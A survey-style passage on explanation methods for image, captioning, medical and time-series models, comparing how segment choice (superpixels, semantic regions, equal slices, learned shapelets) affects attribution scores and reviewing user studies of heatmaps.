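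Somani and Prasad asked whether heatmaps could replace hand-drawn outlines as training data for segmentation networks. A heatmap that covers only a bird's belly fails for that purpose, but it may still be an accurate explanation, because a classifier doesn't need the whole bird if the belly identifies the species. They conclude that when a heatmap matches the outline poorly, the heatmap can be faulty or it can correctly show that the model is biased.

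Hiding parts of the bird can help to tell these cases apart. If a heatmap highlights only the belly, there are five main possibilities:

| Belly hidden | Rest of the bird hidden | Whole bird hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | No change | Score falls | The classifier used the belly, and the heatmap is right |
| No change | Score falls | Score falls | The heatmap highlights the wrong part |
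| Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | The classifier needs both parts, and the heatmap missed one |
| No change | No change | Score falls | Either part is enough, and the heatmap shows only one |
| No change | No change | No change | The evidence is outside the bird, or the background is enough without it |

Extending the heatmap to cover the whole bird would produce the same picture in all five cases. This would correct an omission in the third and fourth, but in the first it would hide the fact that only the belly mattered. The results also depend on what fills the removed region, since a bird-shaped hole could keep the score high in the third column.

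The same reasoning applies to highlights outside the object. If a heatmap for "boat" highlights the water, we can hide the water to test whether the classifier relies on it. With LIME, some of the highlighting outside the object comes from superpixels that straddle its edge.

Somani and Prasad also gave Segment Anything a combination of several heatmaps and let it complete the outlines. The results matched hand-drawn outlines almost as well as those of a network trained on such outlines, scoring 78.4 against the network's 79.4. They credit Segment Anything's ability to correct and extend incomplete hints. A completed outline can fit the object closely without showing how much of it the classifier used.

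Even when an explanation highlights the right region, the information behind that region's score may come from elsewhere in the image. In a vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with every other, so the evidence the network assigns to a bird's wing may come partly from its head. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) proposes a test for classifiers that explain their decisions through regions. The test removes everything except the wing, then removes only the wing, and compares the evidence credited to the wing each time. If that evidence changes when the rest of the picture is removed, it did not come from the wing alone.

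### Soft edges and averaged heatmaps

Most comparisons of these methods change several things at once. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied each step separately. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Their measure compares how well a prediction survives when the lowest-scoring pixels disappear first with how well it survives when the highest-scoring ones do. A larger gap is better. These are the average gaps, in percentage points, with LIME's formula and segments hidden behind soft-edged masks:

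| Segments | One score for each segment | A score for each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| SLIC superpixels | 17.4 | 18.2 |

Scores for each pixel did better with all five formulas tested, and superpixels did better than squares. The per-pixel method hides about 49 segments and calculates one score for each. It then gives every pixel a blend of the scores of nearby segments, so the map changes gradually across the borders. The result is evidence against hard edges, but it doesn't show that single pixels are better units than regions.

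The choice of formula mattered less than the choice of segments. This agrees with Knab and colleagues' finding that four versions of LIME gave nearly the same results on most tests, while changing the segments often made a large difference. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, the number of altered copies mattered even more. With random hiding, LIME's gap rose from 6.8 points with 50 copies to 24.1 with 400, but only to 25.8 with several thousand. They caution that nobody knows whether a better score on such a test makes a map more useful to people.

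Averaging an existing heatmap within segments has mixed effects. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* tested this on 1,000 pictures, using SLIC superpixels and segments based on the network's activations. The test removed the pixels with the lowest heatmap scores first, so a higher figure means the network's score stayed high for longer.

| Heatmap | Pixel scores | Averaged in SLIC superpixels | Averaged in activation-based segments |
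|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.1 | 69.3 | 61.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |

Averaging greatly improved one method but did not help the other. The activation-based segments had no consistent advantage over SLIC, although they should better match how the network divides the scene. The researchers doubt the test itself, because the removal order they found by searching for the highest possible result hid the bird first.

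Activation-based segments also depend on the number of groups the method is set to produce. It sorts pixels with similar activations into the same group. In the earlier example, the person shared a segment with nearby wheels when there were five groups, but had her own segment when there were ten.

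## Image captioning: semantic regions against a square grid

The methods in the last section explain classifiers, which give every class a score. A captioning model writes a sentence, so there is no obvious number to track as parts of the image are removed. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, found a way to compute one. They then used Kernel SHAP with two kinds of segment, a grid of 12 squares and a set of 11 regions taken from the captioning model's own visual features, and compared the results.

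The tested model, OFA, writes captions and answers questions about pictures. In one example, a person holds a glass. Asked "What is the subject doing?", OFA answers "drinking".

### From a caption to a number

Captioning models write one word or word fragment at a time, and they compute a score for each possible next one. Many explanations use those scores and produce a separate heatmap for every word, so a ten-word caption needs at least ten heatmaps, and none of them covers the meaning of the sentence. Cafagna and colleagues compare whole captions instead. A language model converts each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and captions with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score for an altered picture is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

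$$s = \cos(e_{\text{ref}}, e') = \frac{e_{\text{ref}} \cdot e'}{\lVert e_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert e'\rVert}$$

Here $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the vector for the original caption and $e'$ is the vector for the altered picture's caption. Identical captions score 1. Suppose hiding the glass changes "drinking" to "smiling", and the cosine between the two captions is 0.4. Hiding the glass then lowers the score by 0.6, while hiding a patch of wall that leaves the caption unchanged does not lower it.

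A single number doesn't show how the caption's meaning changed. If the caption is "a woman drinking wine", hiding the woman might give "a glass of wine" and hiding the glass might give "a woman smiling". Both captions could be equally far from the original, so both regions would get similar scores, and the reader would not learn which region was responsible for which word. Separate heatmaps for each word show this better.

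### Kernel SHAP on regions

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the Shapley value of each region. It works like LIME, except for how much each altered copy of the picture counts in the fit. With $M$ regions, of which $|z|$ are visible, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

If the fit uses this weight and includes every possible set of regions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Among partly hidden copies, those with only one region visible or only one hidden get the most weight. With 12 squares, such a copy has about 250 times the weight of one with six squares visible. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete picture and the empty one, so the fit has to match the model's score for both.

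Every extra region doubles the number of sets, so 11 regions have 2,048 sets and 12 squares have 4,096. Cafagna and colleagues save time by running the sets with the highest weight first, which gave errors orders of magnitude smaller than choosing sets at random. Even so, 2,048 runs are too few for a fine grid. With 64 squares, they cover the sets with exactly one square visible or exactly one hidden, and only about half of those with two. The maps for finer grids became unreliable, so the main comparison uses a very coarse grid.

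The grid is a weak baseline because its squares ignore colour and edges. The paper calls them "superpixels", but the superpixels in LIME take both into account. If the semantic regions outperform the grid, that is little evidence that they would also outperform segments that follow visible borders.

### Regions from the model's own features

The semantic regions come from a technique called Deep Feature Factorization. The visual part of OFA ends in a small grid of cells, each with many activations. The technique arranges these in a table $A$, with one row for each cell and one column for each channel, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

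$$A \approx HW$$

Each row of $W$ is a pattern of activations that tend to occur together. The matching column of $H$ records how strongly each cell shows that pattern. Rearranging the column into a grid, enlarging it to the size of the picture and applying a threshold turns it into a region. Ten patterns give ten regions, and an eleventh covers the rest of the picture.

In the drinking picture, three of the ten regions matched the face, the glass and the shirt. Several others were geometric patterns along the edges and corners, which Cafagna and colleagues found whatever the picture showed, so the word "semantic" fits some of the regions poorly. The researchers claim that the regions reflect what the network has learned, whether or not people would draw them the same way. That claim is limited, because the factorization extracts the main patterns in one layer without showing which of them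 the model used for a particular answer.

Each square has one flat colour, but the shading varies within a semantic region. The researchers multiply the region's Shapley value by its column of $H$, so the colour is stronger where the pattern is stronger. This extra detail shows where the network detected the pattern. It doesn't measure how much each part of the region contributed to the answer, because Kernel SHAP only hid the region as a whole.

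### Regions from an outside model

Deep Feature Factorization suits networks like the one in OFA. It gave coarser regions on vision transformers, and regions that covered most of the image on a network that represents pictures as overlapping boxes. For such cases, Cafagna and colleagues suggest STEGO, a separate segmentation network that usually found fewer than ten regions with finer outlines. But in the published version of the paper, they call this solution "not optimal", because the regions then reflect what STEGO has learned. For example, if a captioning model recognised drinking from a hand, a glass and a mouth close together, a separate network might put them in different segments, and the segments would not show that the combination mattered.

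Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) accepted this risk in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*. They found that factorization gave noisy regions on photographs taken by visually impaired people, which are often blurred, so they replaced it with outside segmentation networks. They then measured how well the highest-scoring regions overlapped with the area that contains the answer. On 50 photographs, the average overlap was 0.35 with Segment Anything and 0.45 with a version that looks for objects first. The time per picture fell from 288 seconds to 17. The same model answered the questions throughout, so part of the poor overlap came from the segments, and Azim and colleagues therefore decline to blame it on the model.

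A precise outline can also be a drawback when the method hides a region, because the cover can leave a recognisable silhouette. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) scored objects with the same kind of embedding comparison and tried three ways of covering them. For GPT-4o, the method ranked the object needed to answer the question first in 57.6 per cent of cases when the cover followed the object's outline, 53.2 per cent when it was a rectangle that also hid parts of neighbouring objects, and 60.6 per cent when it was a rectangle that left the neighbours visible. These figures show how often the method picked the object that the question was about, which isn't necessarily the object the model used.

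### Regrouping changes the score

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, point out that the units are the players in the Shapley game, so different units give a different explanation. Three inputs are enough to show it. Suppose a model multiplies them,

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3,$$

and all three are 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 until the last input arrives, so the last one gets all the credit. Each input comes last in a third of the possible orders and has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two inputs form one segment, there are only two players, and each comes last half the time.

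| Units | Inputs 1 and 2 together | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, with the first two scores added | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Inputs 1 and 2 as one segment | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both rows are calculated correctly and add up to 1. The score of the third input rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although neither that input nor the model has changed. A model that outputs the largest of the three inputs gives the same figures, because the first input to arrive then gets all the credit. The effect therefore occurs both when inputs matter only in combination and when they duplicate each other.

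Pooled scores depend on how many inputs a segment contains, while direct scores depend on how many segments there are. If a model needs all of 100 pixels, and 99 of them lie in one segment, pooling gives the two segments 0.99 and 0.01, while direct scoring gives them 0.5 each. Splitting an object into more segments can also increase its total direct score. If a model needs both a dog and a ball to produce a caption, and each is one segment, each scores 0.5. If the dog is split into three segments and the model needs all of them, the dog's total rises to 0.75.

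A gap between a pooled score and a direct score is therefore not evidence that either is unfaithful. Similarly, the scores of the squares that cover the glass need not add up to the score of the glass as a single region. A better comparison is to hide the segments that each method ranks highest and measure the effect on the model, although this favours direct scores if the test hides segments in the same way as the method that produced them.

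Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the pooled and direct Shapley values agree if the model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. With a fixed baseline, as in the example, the first condition is enough. They note that real problems rarely meet these conditions. In their simulations, non-linear interactions between groups produced large differences between the two values even when the inputs were independent.

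In their captioning study, Cafagna and colleagues inspected 40 pairs of maps, each with one map based on semantic regions and one on a square grid, and found that about 10 per cent of the pairs diverged to some extent. For the answer "on a dirty road", the semantic regions gave positive scores to the road and negative ones to the person and animals, while the grid scores partly contradicted this. Nobody checked which map was closer to what the OFA model used to produce the answer.

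### What fourteen researchers thought

Cafagna and colleagues used the same 40 pictures in a test with people. They recruited 14 AI researchers from their own network, 12 of them doctoral students, all familiar with explanation methods. Each person saw every picture once, with one of the two kinds of map, the question and OFA's answer. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement), so lower ratings are better.

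| Statement, in short | Semantic regions | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detail: the areas are detailed enough to understand how the model produced the caption | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| Satisfaction: I feel that I understand how the system decides | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Completeness: the areas cover everything relevant to the caption | 2.50 | 2.48 |

The semantic regions did slightly better on detail and satisfaction but not on completeness, where the researchers had also expected a gain. The differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, which had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.5, and every median was 2. With roughly 280 ratings for each kind of map, the gap in detail is a little over two standard errors and the gap in satisfaction is about one and a half. This calculation treats the ratings as independent, which is doubtful because 14 people rated the same 40 pictures.

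The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.23. According to the preprint, people "consistently" perceived the semantic explanations as better. The published version changes this to "generally", which is closer to the results.

Like the ratings of DSEG-LIME, these ratings measure which maps people prefer, not whether they understood the model, since nobody had to predict how OFA would answer if the glass were missing. Raters also had to judge the completeness statement by which parts of the picture were relevant to the caption, because they couldn't see which parts OFA had used. A faithful map of a model that relied on the background might well get a poor rating. Some participants reported that wrong captions had influenced their ratings, though there was almost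 no correlation between the ratings and caption quality.

People showed a clearer preference when they saw the maps together. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to rank four maps by how much they helped them understand a classifier's prediction. Maps built from regions of similar colour came first in 51 per cent of the rankings, and maps built from rectangles came first in 6 per cent, though both used similar Shapley methods. The colour-based regions follow colour and shape but use no information about which objects are present, so people may like visible borders as much as meaningful regions.

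### Organs and blocks in CT scans

Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, applied Kernel SHAP to a network that outlines the lymph nodes and spleen in CT scans for planning radiotherapy. They too had to turn the network's output into a number. One of their measures is the overlap between the original outline and the one the network produces when some regions are hidden. They hid a region by replacing it with the value for air.

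They compared three kinds of region: whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ borders. A separate network found the organs. As in Pihlgren and Främling's test, each figure is the difference between the results of removing the lowest-scoring regions first and removing the highest-scoring regions first, so a larger figure is better.

| What the scores explain | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut at organ borders |
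|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Support for points inside the original outline | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| False positives | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks did best in the first two rows partly because they can contain the tissue that the network is supposed to outline. Hiding the spleen spoils the outline of the spleen, but a doctor learns little from that. The blocks also cover more of the scan, since the organ-based regions leave out everything outside the labelled organs. Brioso and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare region types by these figures alone. DSEG-LIME's lead over superpixels raised the same problem.

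Blocks cut at organ borders did best on false positives. Some organs had parts with opposite signs, which a single score for the whole organ would merge. The researchers suggest that this could help find the causes of errors. In their formula, however, a false positive is a point the network adds to its own original outline after regions are hidden. The formula doesn't use a doctor's outline, so the result doesn't show that the method can find the causes of medical errors.

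*Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) had instead scored single points in chest CT scans and pooled those scores by organ. As the three-input example shows, a pooled score for an organ can differ from a direct score for the same organ, even if both are correct for the same network.

Direct scoring took about an hour per scan for whole organs and two hours or more for the blocks, and Brioso and colleagues tested only eight scans. They regard organs as the easiest regions for clinicians to interpret, but no clinicians took part in the evaluation.

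## Time series classification: meaningful segments against equal slices

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of stars over time, and one collection of these recordings has 4,767 measurements per star. Exact Shapley values for single measurements would take one classifier run for every possible set of measurements, and the number of sets has 1,436 digits. With ten segments, there are only 1,024 sets. Sampling a few orders in which to add the measurements or segments takes less computation, but each order still takes one run per measurement or segment. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that using segments reduces computation by a few orders of magnitude.

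Neighbouring measurements duplicate each other, as neighbouring pixels do, so hiding one changes little. Hiding many scattered measurements breaks up the pattern around each one, so the classifier receives a jagged signal unlike anything in its training data.

Researchers can score segments without hiding any of the signal by pooling the scores of single moments, as Krakowczyk and colleagues did for eye movements, but any faults in those scores carry over. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to networks that classify heartbeats, and found that different families of methods hardly agreed. Even a single method gave different maps when they retrained the network from another random start, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. The maps may have differed because the retrained networks relied on different parts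 of the heartbeat. But SmoothGrad, which had the most consistent maps, kept some of its pattern even after the researchers randomised all the network's weights.

Eye-movement researchers already had names for saccades and fixations, and cardiologists have names for the waves of a heartbeat. Most signals, such as the acceleration of a moving hand, have no named parts, so they have to be divided either into equal time slices or at boundaries chosen by an algorithm.

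### Where algorithms draw the borders

Most segmentation algorithms look for places where the signal changes. Binary segmentation tries every possible split, keeps the one that makes the two parts most uniform, then repeats the search within each part. Suppose a signal has the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the algorithm measures variation by summing distances from each part's median. The total is 20 for the whole signal, 10 after a split behind the second value, and 0 after a split in the middle, so the algorithm splits the signal in the middle.

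Papadeas and colleagues compared equal slices with seven algorithms:

| Method | Where it puts a border |
|---|---|
| Equal slices | At regular intervals |
| Binary segmentation | Where a split makes both parts most uniform |
| Bottom-up | Wherever one remains after merging similar short slices |
| Greedy Gaussian | Where the typical value or the spread changes |
| Information gain | Where a split most reduces the disorder within the parts |
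| Kernel change point detection | Where the average shifts, after a transformation of the values |
| ClaSP | Where a small classifier can best tell the stretches before from those after |
| NNSegment | Where neighbouring windows stop resembling the same other part of the signal |

None of these algorithms uses the classifier being explained, so they can put a border at a change that doesn't affect its output, or split a pattern that decides the class. The spike in a heartbeat rises and falls steeply, so an algorithm that looks for changes might well split it. Superpixels have the same weakness, because they follow colour whether or not the network relies on it.

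### Equal slices hold their own

Papadeas and colleagues used five datasets, with recordings from 150 to 4,767 points long: hand positions during two gestures, hand acceleration, electrical signals from eye movements, the Kepler stars, and joint positions during a weightlifting exercise. They explained four classifiers, and only the ResNet was a neural network.

They judged the explanations with two perturbation tests. InterpretTime replaces the highest-scoring moments with random or average values. AUC Difference replaces them with values from the average recording of another class. It also runs in reverse, starting from that average recording and restoring the highest-scoring moments first. InterpretTime ignores negative scores, while AUC Difference ranks scores by absolute value.

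For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation made hardly any difference. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend equal slices, which require no computation. But they also report that the other algorithms often produced segments of very similar length. If two methods each divide a recording into ten segments of nearly equal length, the borders fall in nearly the same places, so much of the experiment compared equal slices with nearly equal ones. The algorithms produced some very uneven segmentations only on the Kepler recordings.

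The researchers also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. Their published results compare segmentation methods, baselines and kinds of perturbation, but not different numbers of segments, so this claim has less support. It is still plausible. Suppose a 40-point spike decides the class of a 360-point recording. The slices that touch the spike contain at most 10 points from outside it if each slice is 10 points long, but at least 50 if each is 90 points long. Narrow slices can therefore fit almost any event closely, wherever their borders fall.

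In *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, Neves, Folgado and colleagues found that shorter windows need many more altered copies of a heartbeat to produce meaningful scores, while longer windows merge parts that a doctor would want to assess separately. After initial experiments, they chose nine windows per heartbeat and 1,000 copies.

Papadeas and colleagues examined three exceptions. For the ResNet on the Kepler data, binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian did worse than the other methods when the test filled the altered time points with random noise and the Shapley values used a baseline of zero. They did better than the others when the filler was the overall average, especially if the baseline was an average recording. The ranking of the methods depended on the filler, so it is weak evidence about which borders were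 better.

The other two exceptions involved MiniRocket, a fast classifier that isn't a neural network, on the gesture and weightlifting data. In both cases, the results depended on the baseline. AUC Difference scores were better with an average recording as the baseline than with zeros for every segmentation, but on the gesture data InterpretTime scores were better with zeros. The researchers suspect that InterpretTime is unreliable for classifiers trained without added noise, as theirs were.

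### Correcting for length

Both tests rank single moments, so every moment needs a score of its own. The simplest solution is to give each moment the score of its whole segment, but this favours long segments. Papadeas and colleagues divide the segment's Shapley value by its length instead:

$$\phi_t = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

Here $\phi_S$ is the score of segment $S$, $|S|$ is the number of points in it, and $\phi_t$ is the score of each point. Suppose one segment has 50 points and a score of 0.4, and another has 5 points and a score of 0.3.

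| Segment | Score | Sum if every point gets the full score | Score per point after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.4 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 5 points | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The two segments change places. The corrected scores also add up to the segment's original score, unlike scores copied to every point.

If a perturbation test alters five points, without the correction they come from the 50-point segment, and altering them may hardly affect the output. With the correction, they make up the whole short segment, and altering them could lower the output by about 0.3. Papadeas and colleagues found the largest gains for the methods and datasets with the most uneven segments, and practically no change for equal slices, where every score is divided by the same number. Any comparison between equal and uneven segments needs this correction. Without it, the uneven segments score worse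 because of their lengths rather than their borders.

However, the corrected scores show where the evidence is most concentrated, much as concept influence does when it divides by a segment's share of the picture. The long segment still contributed more to the output in total, so someone who wants to know which part of the recording mattered most should see the uncorrected scores, 0.4 and 0.3.

### Segments learned from the classes

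In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object to equal slices because they can split a meaningful pattern or merge unrelated ones. Their method, ShapeX, learns its segments from labelled recordings by finding shapelets, short patterns that help distinguish the classes. Training favours patterns that predict the class, closely match some stretch of the recording and differ from one another.

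To explain a new recording, ShapeX slides each learned pattern along it and measures the fit at every moment. The moments where the fit exceeds a threshold form a segment. ShapeX hides a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that a baseline of zero can create. It then estimates the segment's Shapley value using only sets of segments connected to it in time. Finally, it takes the absolute value and divides it by the segment's length.

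The first tests used artificial recordings of 800 points in which the researchers had planted patterns. The type or number of patterns determined the class, so the researchers knew where the evidence was. They also used heart traces, with the QRS complex (the spike in each heartbeat) marked as the right answer. A transformer made the predictions. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the highest attribution scores match the marked stretches perfectly.

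| Data | ShapeX | Best other method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of planted patterns, same height as the background | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Count of planted patterns, taller than the background | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Heart traces | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Across the four artificial datasets, ShapeX scored on average 58 per cent higher than the runner-up. The leads are large, but the heart result is weak evidence of faithfulness because the markings only show where the spikes are, and the network may have used something else. The task was to detect atrial fibrillation, which doctors also recognise by missing P-waves, the small waves before the spike. If a network relied on the missing P-waves, a faithful explanation would score poorly against the markings.

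Two of the researchers' own results add to this doubt. One variant skipped the Shapley values and used the fit of the learned patterns directly as the scores. This variant doesn't need to run the classifier, yet it reached 0.70 on the heart traces, compared with 0.72 for the full method. ShapeX also reached 0.72 whichever of three networks it was explaining, while Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but it could equally mean that the explanation depends mostly on the learned patterns and very little on the network. Grouping the moments into segments did help the high scores cover the whole spike, raising a measure of this coverage from 0.38 to 0.70.

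In a further test on 112 public datasets, the researchers altered the lowest-scoring moments first and measured how well the classifier still worked. ShapeX had the highest average at every level of alteration. On two datasets, they also replaced its segments with equal slices, trying several lengths, and the results were clearly worse.

This last result seems to contradict Papadeas and colleagues, but the two studies compared equal slices with different segmentation methods. The seven algorithms in the earlier table look for changes in the signal without using the classes. ShapeX learns which patterns distinguish the classes, so its borders are more likely to match what a classifier responds to. The findings can both be true if segments based on signal changes are no better than equal slices, but segments learned from the classes are better.

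How the patterns are learned also matters a lot. When Huang and colleagues took their patterns from ShapeFormer, another method for learning shapelets, the result on the heart traces fell from 0.72 to 0.47, not far above the result for Integrated Gradients.

ShapeX's segments also differ from equal slices in that they need not cover the whole recording, and any stretch that matches no pattern gets no score. This is an advantage if those stretches are irrelevant, but if the classifier relies on a fault in the recording that none of the patterns resembles, ShapeX can't reveal it. Two datasets are also too few to show that learned segments generally beat equal slices, particularly since users have to choose the number and length of the patterns and may need to adjust them for each dataset.

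### Loan applications and building blocks of work

*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) compares single entries in business logs with two kinds of segment. It calls each entry an "event", so its event-level scores correspond to scores for single time points, not for something like a saccade. One log records loan applications, with entries such as the creation of an offer. A network predicts from the first 30 entries whether the application will be accepted or cancelled. The other log comes from a Dutch municipality.

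The paper's own segments follow the usual order of work. The software counts how often each activity directly follows another and gives every step within a segment a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of that step. A step that happens 80 per cent of the time has a penalty of 0.22, and one that happens 2 per cent of the time has a penalty of 3.9. If each border between segments has a penalty of 2, placing one at the rare step lowers the total, but placing one at the common step raises it. This method gave about six to nine segments for the 30 entries of a loan case. The second kind of segment, from a method developed for recommendation systems, gave 15.

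The software found most of the known borders in simulated loan cases. This shows that the segments match stages of the process, but not that a network treats them as units.

To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring units, up to 40 per cent of the entries, with average values from other cases and measured the relative change in the prediction. They then did the same with the low-scoring units. A faithful explanation should give a large change in the first test and a small one in the second. The change can exceed 1 when the original prediction is close to zero, as in a rise from 0.1 to 0.25. These are the averages for the loan log:

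| Units replaced | Predicted outcome | Single entries | Recommendation-system segments | Work-order segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | Acceptance | 0.91 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| High-scoring | Cancellation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Low-scoring | Acceptance | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Low-scoring | Cancellation | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Sahatova and colleagues conclude that single entries are slightly more faithful because they are finer, but the results don't clearly favor any one kind of unit. Their conclusion fits the predicted cancellations. For predicted acceptances, both kinds of segment did better on both tests, though the figures varied widely from case to case. On the municipal log, the three kinds of unit performed almost equally when the researchers replaced high-scoring units.

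The researchers also conclude that segments make the explanations easier to understand, but they did not test this with people. In their example, repeated offers push the prediction towards cancellation, which would be useful for a bank to know. A manager might notice the same pattern from high scores on several individual "create offer" entries. The municipal log had 283 different activities, so few steps were common enough to form longer segments. Its segments averaged about two entries and differed from case to case, so a reader gains little from them.

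### Doctors and heart traces

A small experiment by Neves and colleagues comes closest to testing segments with people. Three doctors or doctors in training read 20 heart traces online. Each trace showed four heartbeats, and the reader classified the last one, first without and then with a coloured explanation. Of the 20 heartbeats they classified, five were normal and 15 abnormal.

| Reader | Correct before the explanation | Effect on the diagnoses | Average usefulness, from 0 to 5 |
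|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist with over 15 years' experience | 70% | One right answer became wrong | 1.6 |
| Recent medical graduate | 80% | One wrong answer became right | 3.1 |
| Resident in geriatrics | 65% | One right answer became wrong | 1.4 |

The graduate and the resident also each changed one wrong answer to another. Five changed answers from three readers are too few to show whether such explanations help or harm, but the comments are more informative. The graduate objected that the highlighted shapes were not the clues doctors learn to look for. For example, doctors recognise a fusion beat, in which two electrical impulses overlap, by comparing the durations of certain parts with those of a normal beat, but the explanations highlighted other parts. Even if the right part had been highlighted, the reader could not have told from the colour that its duration mattered.

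Nobody in the study saw scores for single moments or named waves, so the study also can't show whether the nine windows were better or worse than either.

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, asked two physicians to assess Grad-CAM maps for a network that predicts a patient's sex from a ten-second heart trace. Doctors can't predict sex from a trace, so the researchers hoped the maps would reveal a new clue. The physicians usually read each spike separately and expected the maps to highlight the same part of every spike. Most maps didn't, and the physicians became less confident in the network.

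Pooling the scores by wave, as Krakowczyk and colleagues pooled theirs by phase of the saccade, could have shown whether some part of the spike scored highly on average. Storås and colleagues similarly suggest training the network on one averaged heartbeat per patient. Neither would create a consistent clue if the network didn't use one.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues gave 20 heart traces to 44 cardiology residents and specialists, along with diagnoses from a simulated AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. The readers also saw written explanations, which referred to waves but gave no attribution scores. One example, printed in the companion paper *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), justifies a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation by the absence of P-waves and the irregular timing of the spikes.

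In this experiment and another with knee scans, Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations could have no effect on accuracy or even reduce it. But a cardiologist wrote the explanations for the heart traces, and 40 per cent of them were deliberately wrong or not quite relevant, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to fluent medical reasons of mixed quality. The result is a warning for anyone who labels segments with familiar names, because a reader may accept the name of a wave without checking whether the model used that wave.

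*XForecast* (2024) describes a task that could test understanding more directly. Participants drew their own forecasts for 20 time series, first without and then with a written explanation. Explanations that an automatic measure classed as useful improved the forecasts by 5 per cent, and the others made them 11 per cent worse. The same task would work with highlighted segments.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people predict a model's output or find its mistakes better when the same signal is explained by named events, equal slices or single moments. Such tests are rare across the field. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explanation studies in cardiology by Salih and colleagues, in which 11 per cent of the studies involved clinicians and 43 per cent did not assess the quality of their explanations.

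## Experiments with people who use heatmaps and highlighted regions

Experiments with people are more plentiful for photographs than for signals. Their results can seem contradictory, partly because they measure three different things.

| Measure | What people do | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate explanations or pick the best one | People find the explanation clear or convincing |
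| Predicting the model | Say what the model will do with a new or altered picture, or what it relies on | People have learned something about the model |
| Doing one's own task | Name the bird or diagnose the patient, with the model's help | The explanation is useful for that work |

The ratings of caption explanations and of DSEG-LIME measured how much people liked them. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, one classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many people would call a heatmap of the watermark a poor explanation, but it would help them predict that the model may miss a horse in a picture without the watermark. It wouldn't help them recognise horses, which they can already do.

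### What 68 studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people using heatmaps for image classifiers and similar systems. Müller left out studies that only collected ratings and looked at what people could do, such as how accurately they predicted a model or classified a picture. The literature search dates from February 2024. In 47 of the studies, the researchers compared heatmaps with no explanation:

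| Result | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| No effect | 70% |
| Benefit | 55% |
| Harm | 30% |

The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Müller warns against overinterpreting them because they don't measure how large or consistent the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

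The kind of heatmap mattered less than Müller had expected. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version, 18 found a difference in performance, nine found none, and the rest didn't make the comparison. The clearest differences came from experiments in which people saw only the highlighted parts of a picture and had to say what it showed. When people could see the whole picture, changing the method often made no difference, and even badly distorted heatmaps usually didn't hurt performance. For example, Chu and colleagues found that people guessed the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look, and that the hard part was estimating an age from wrinkles.

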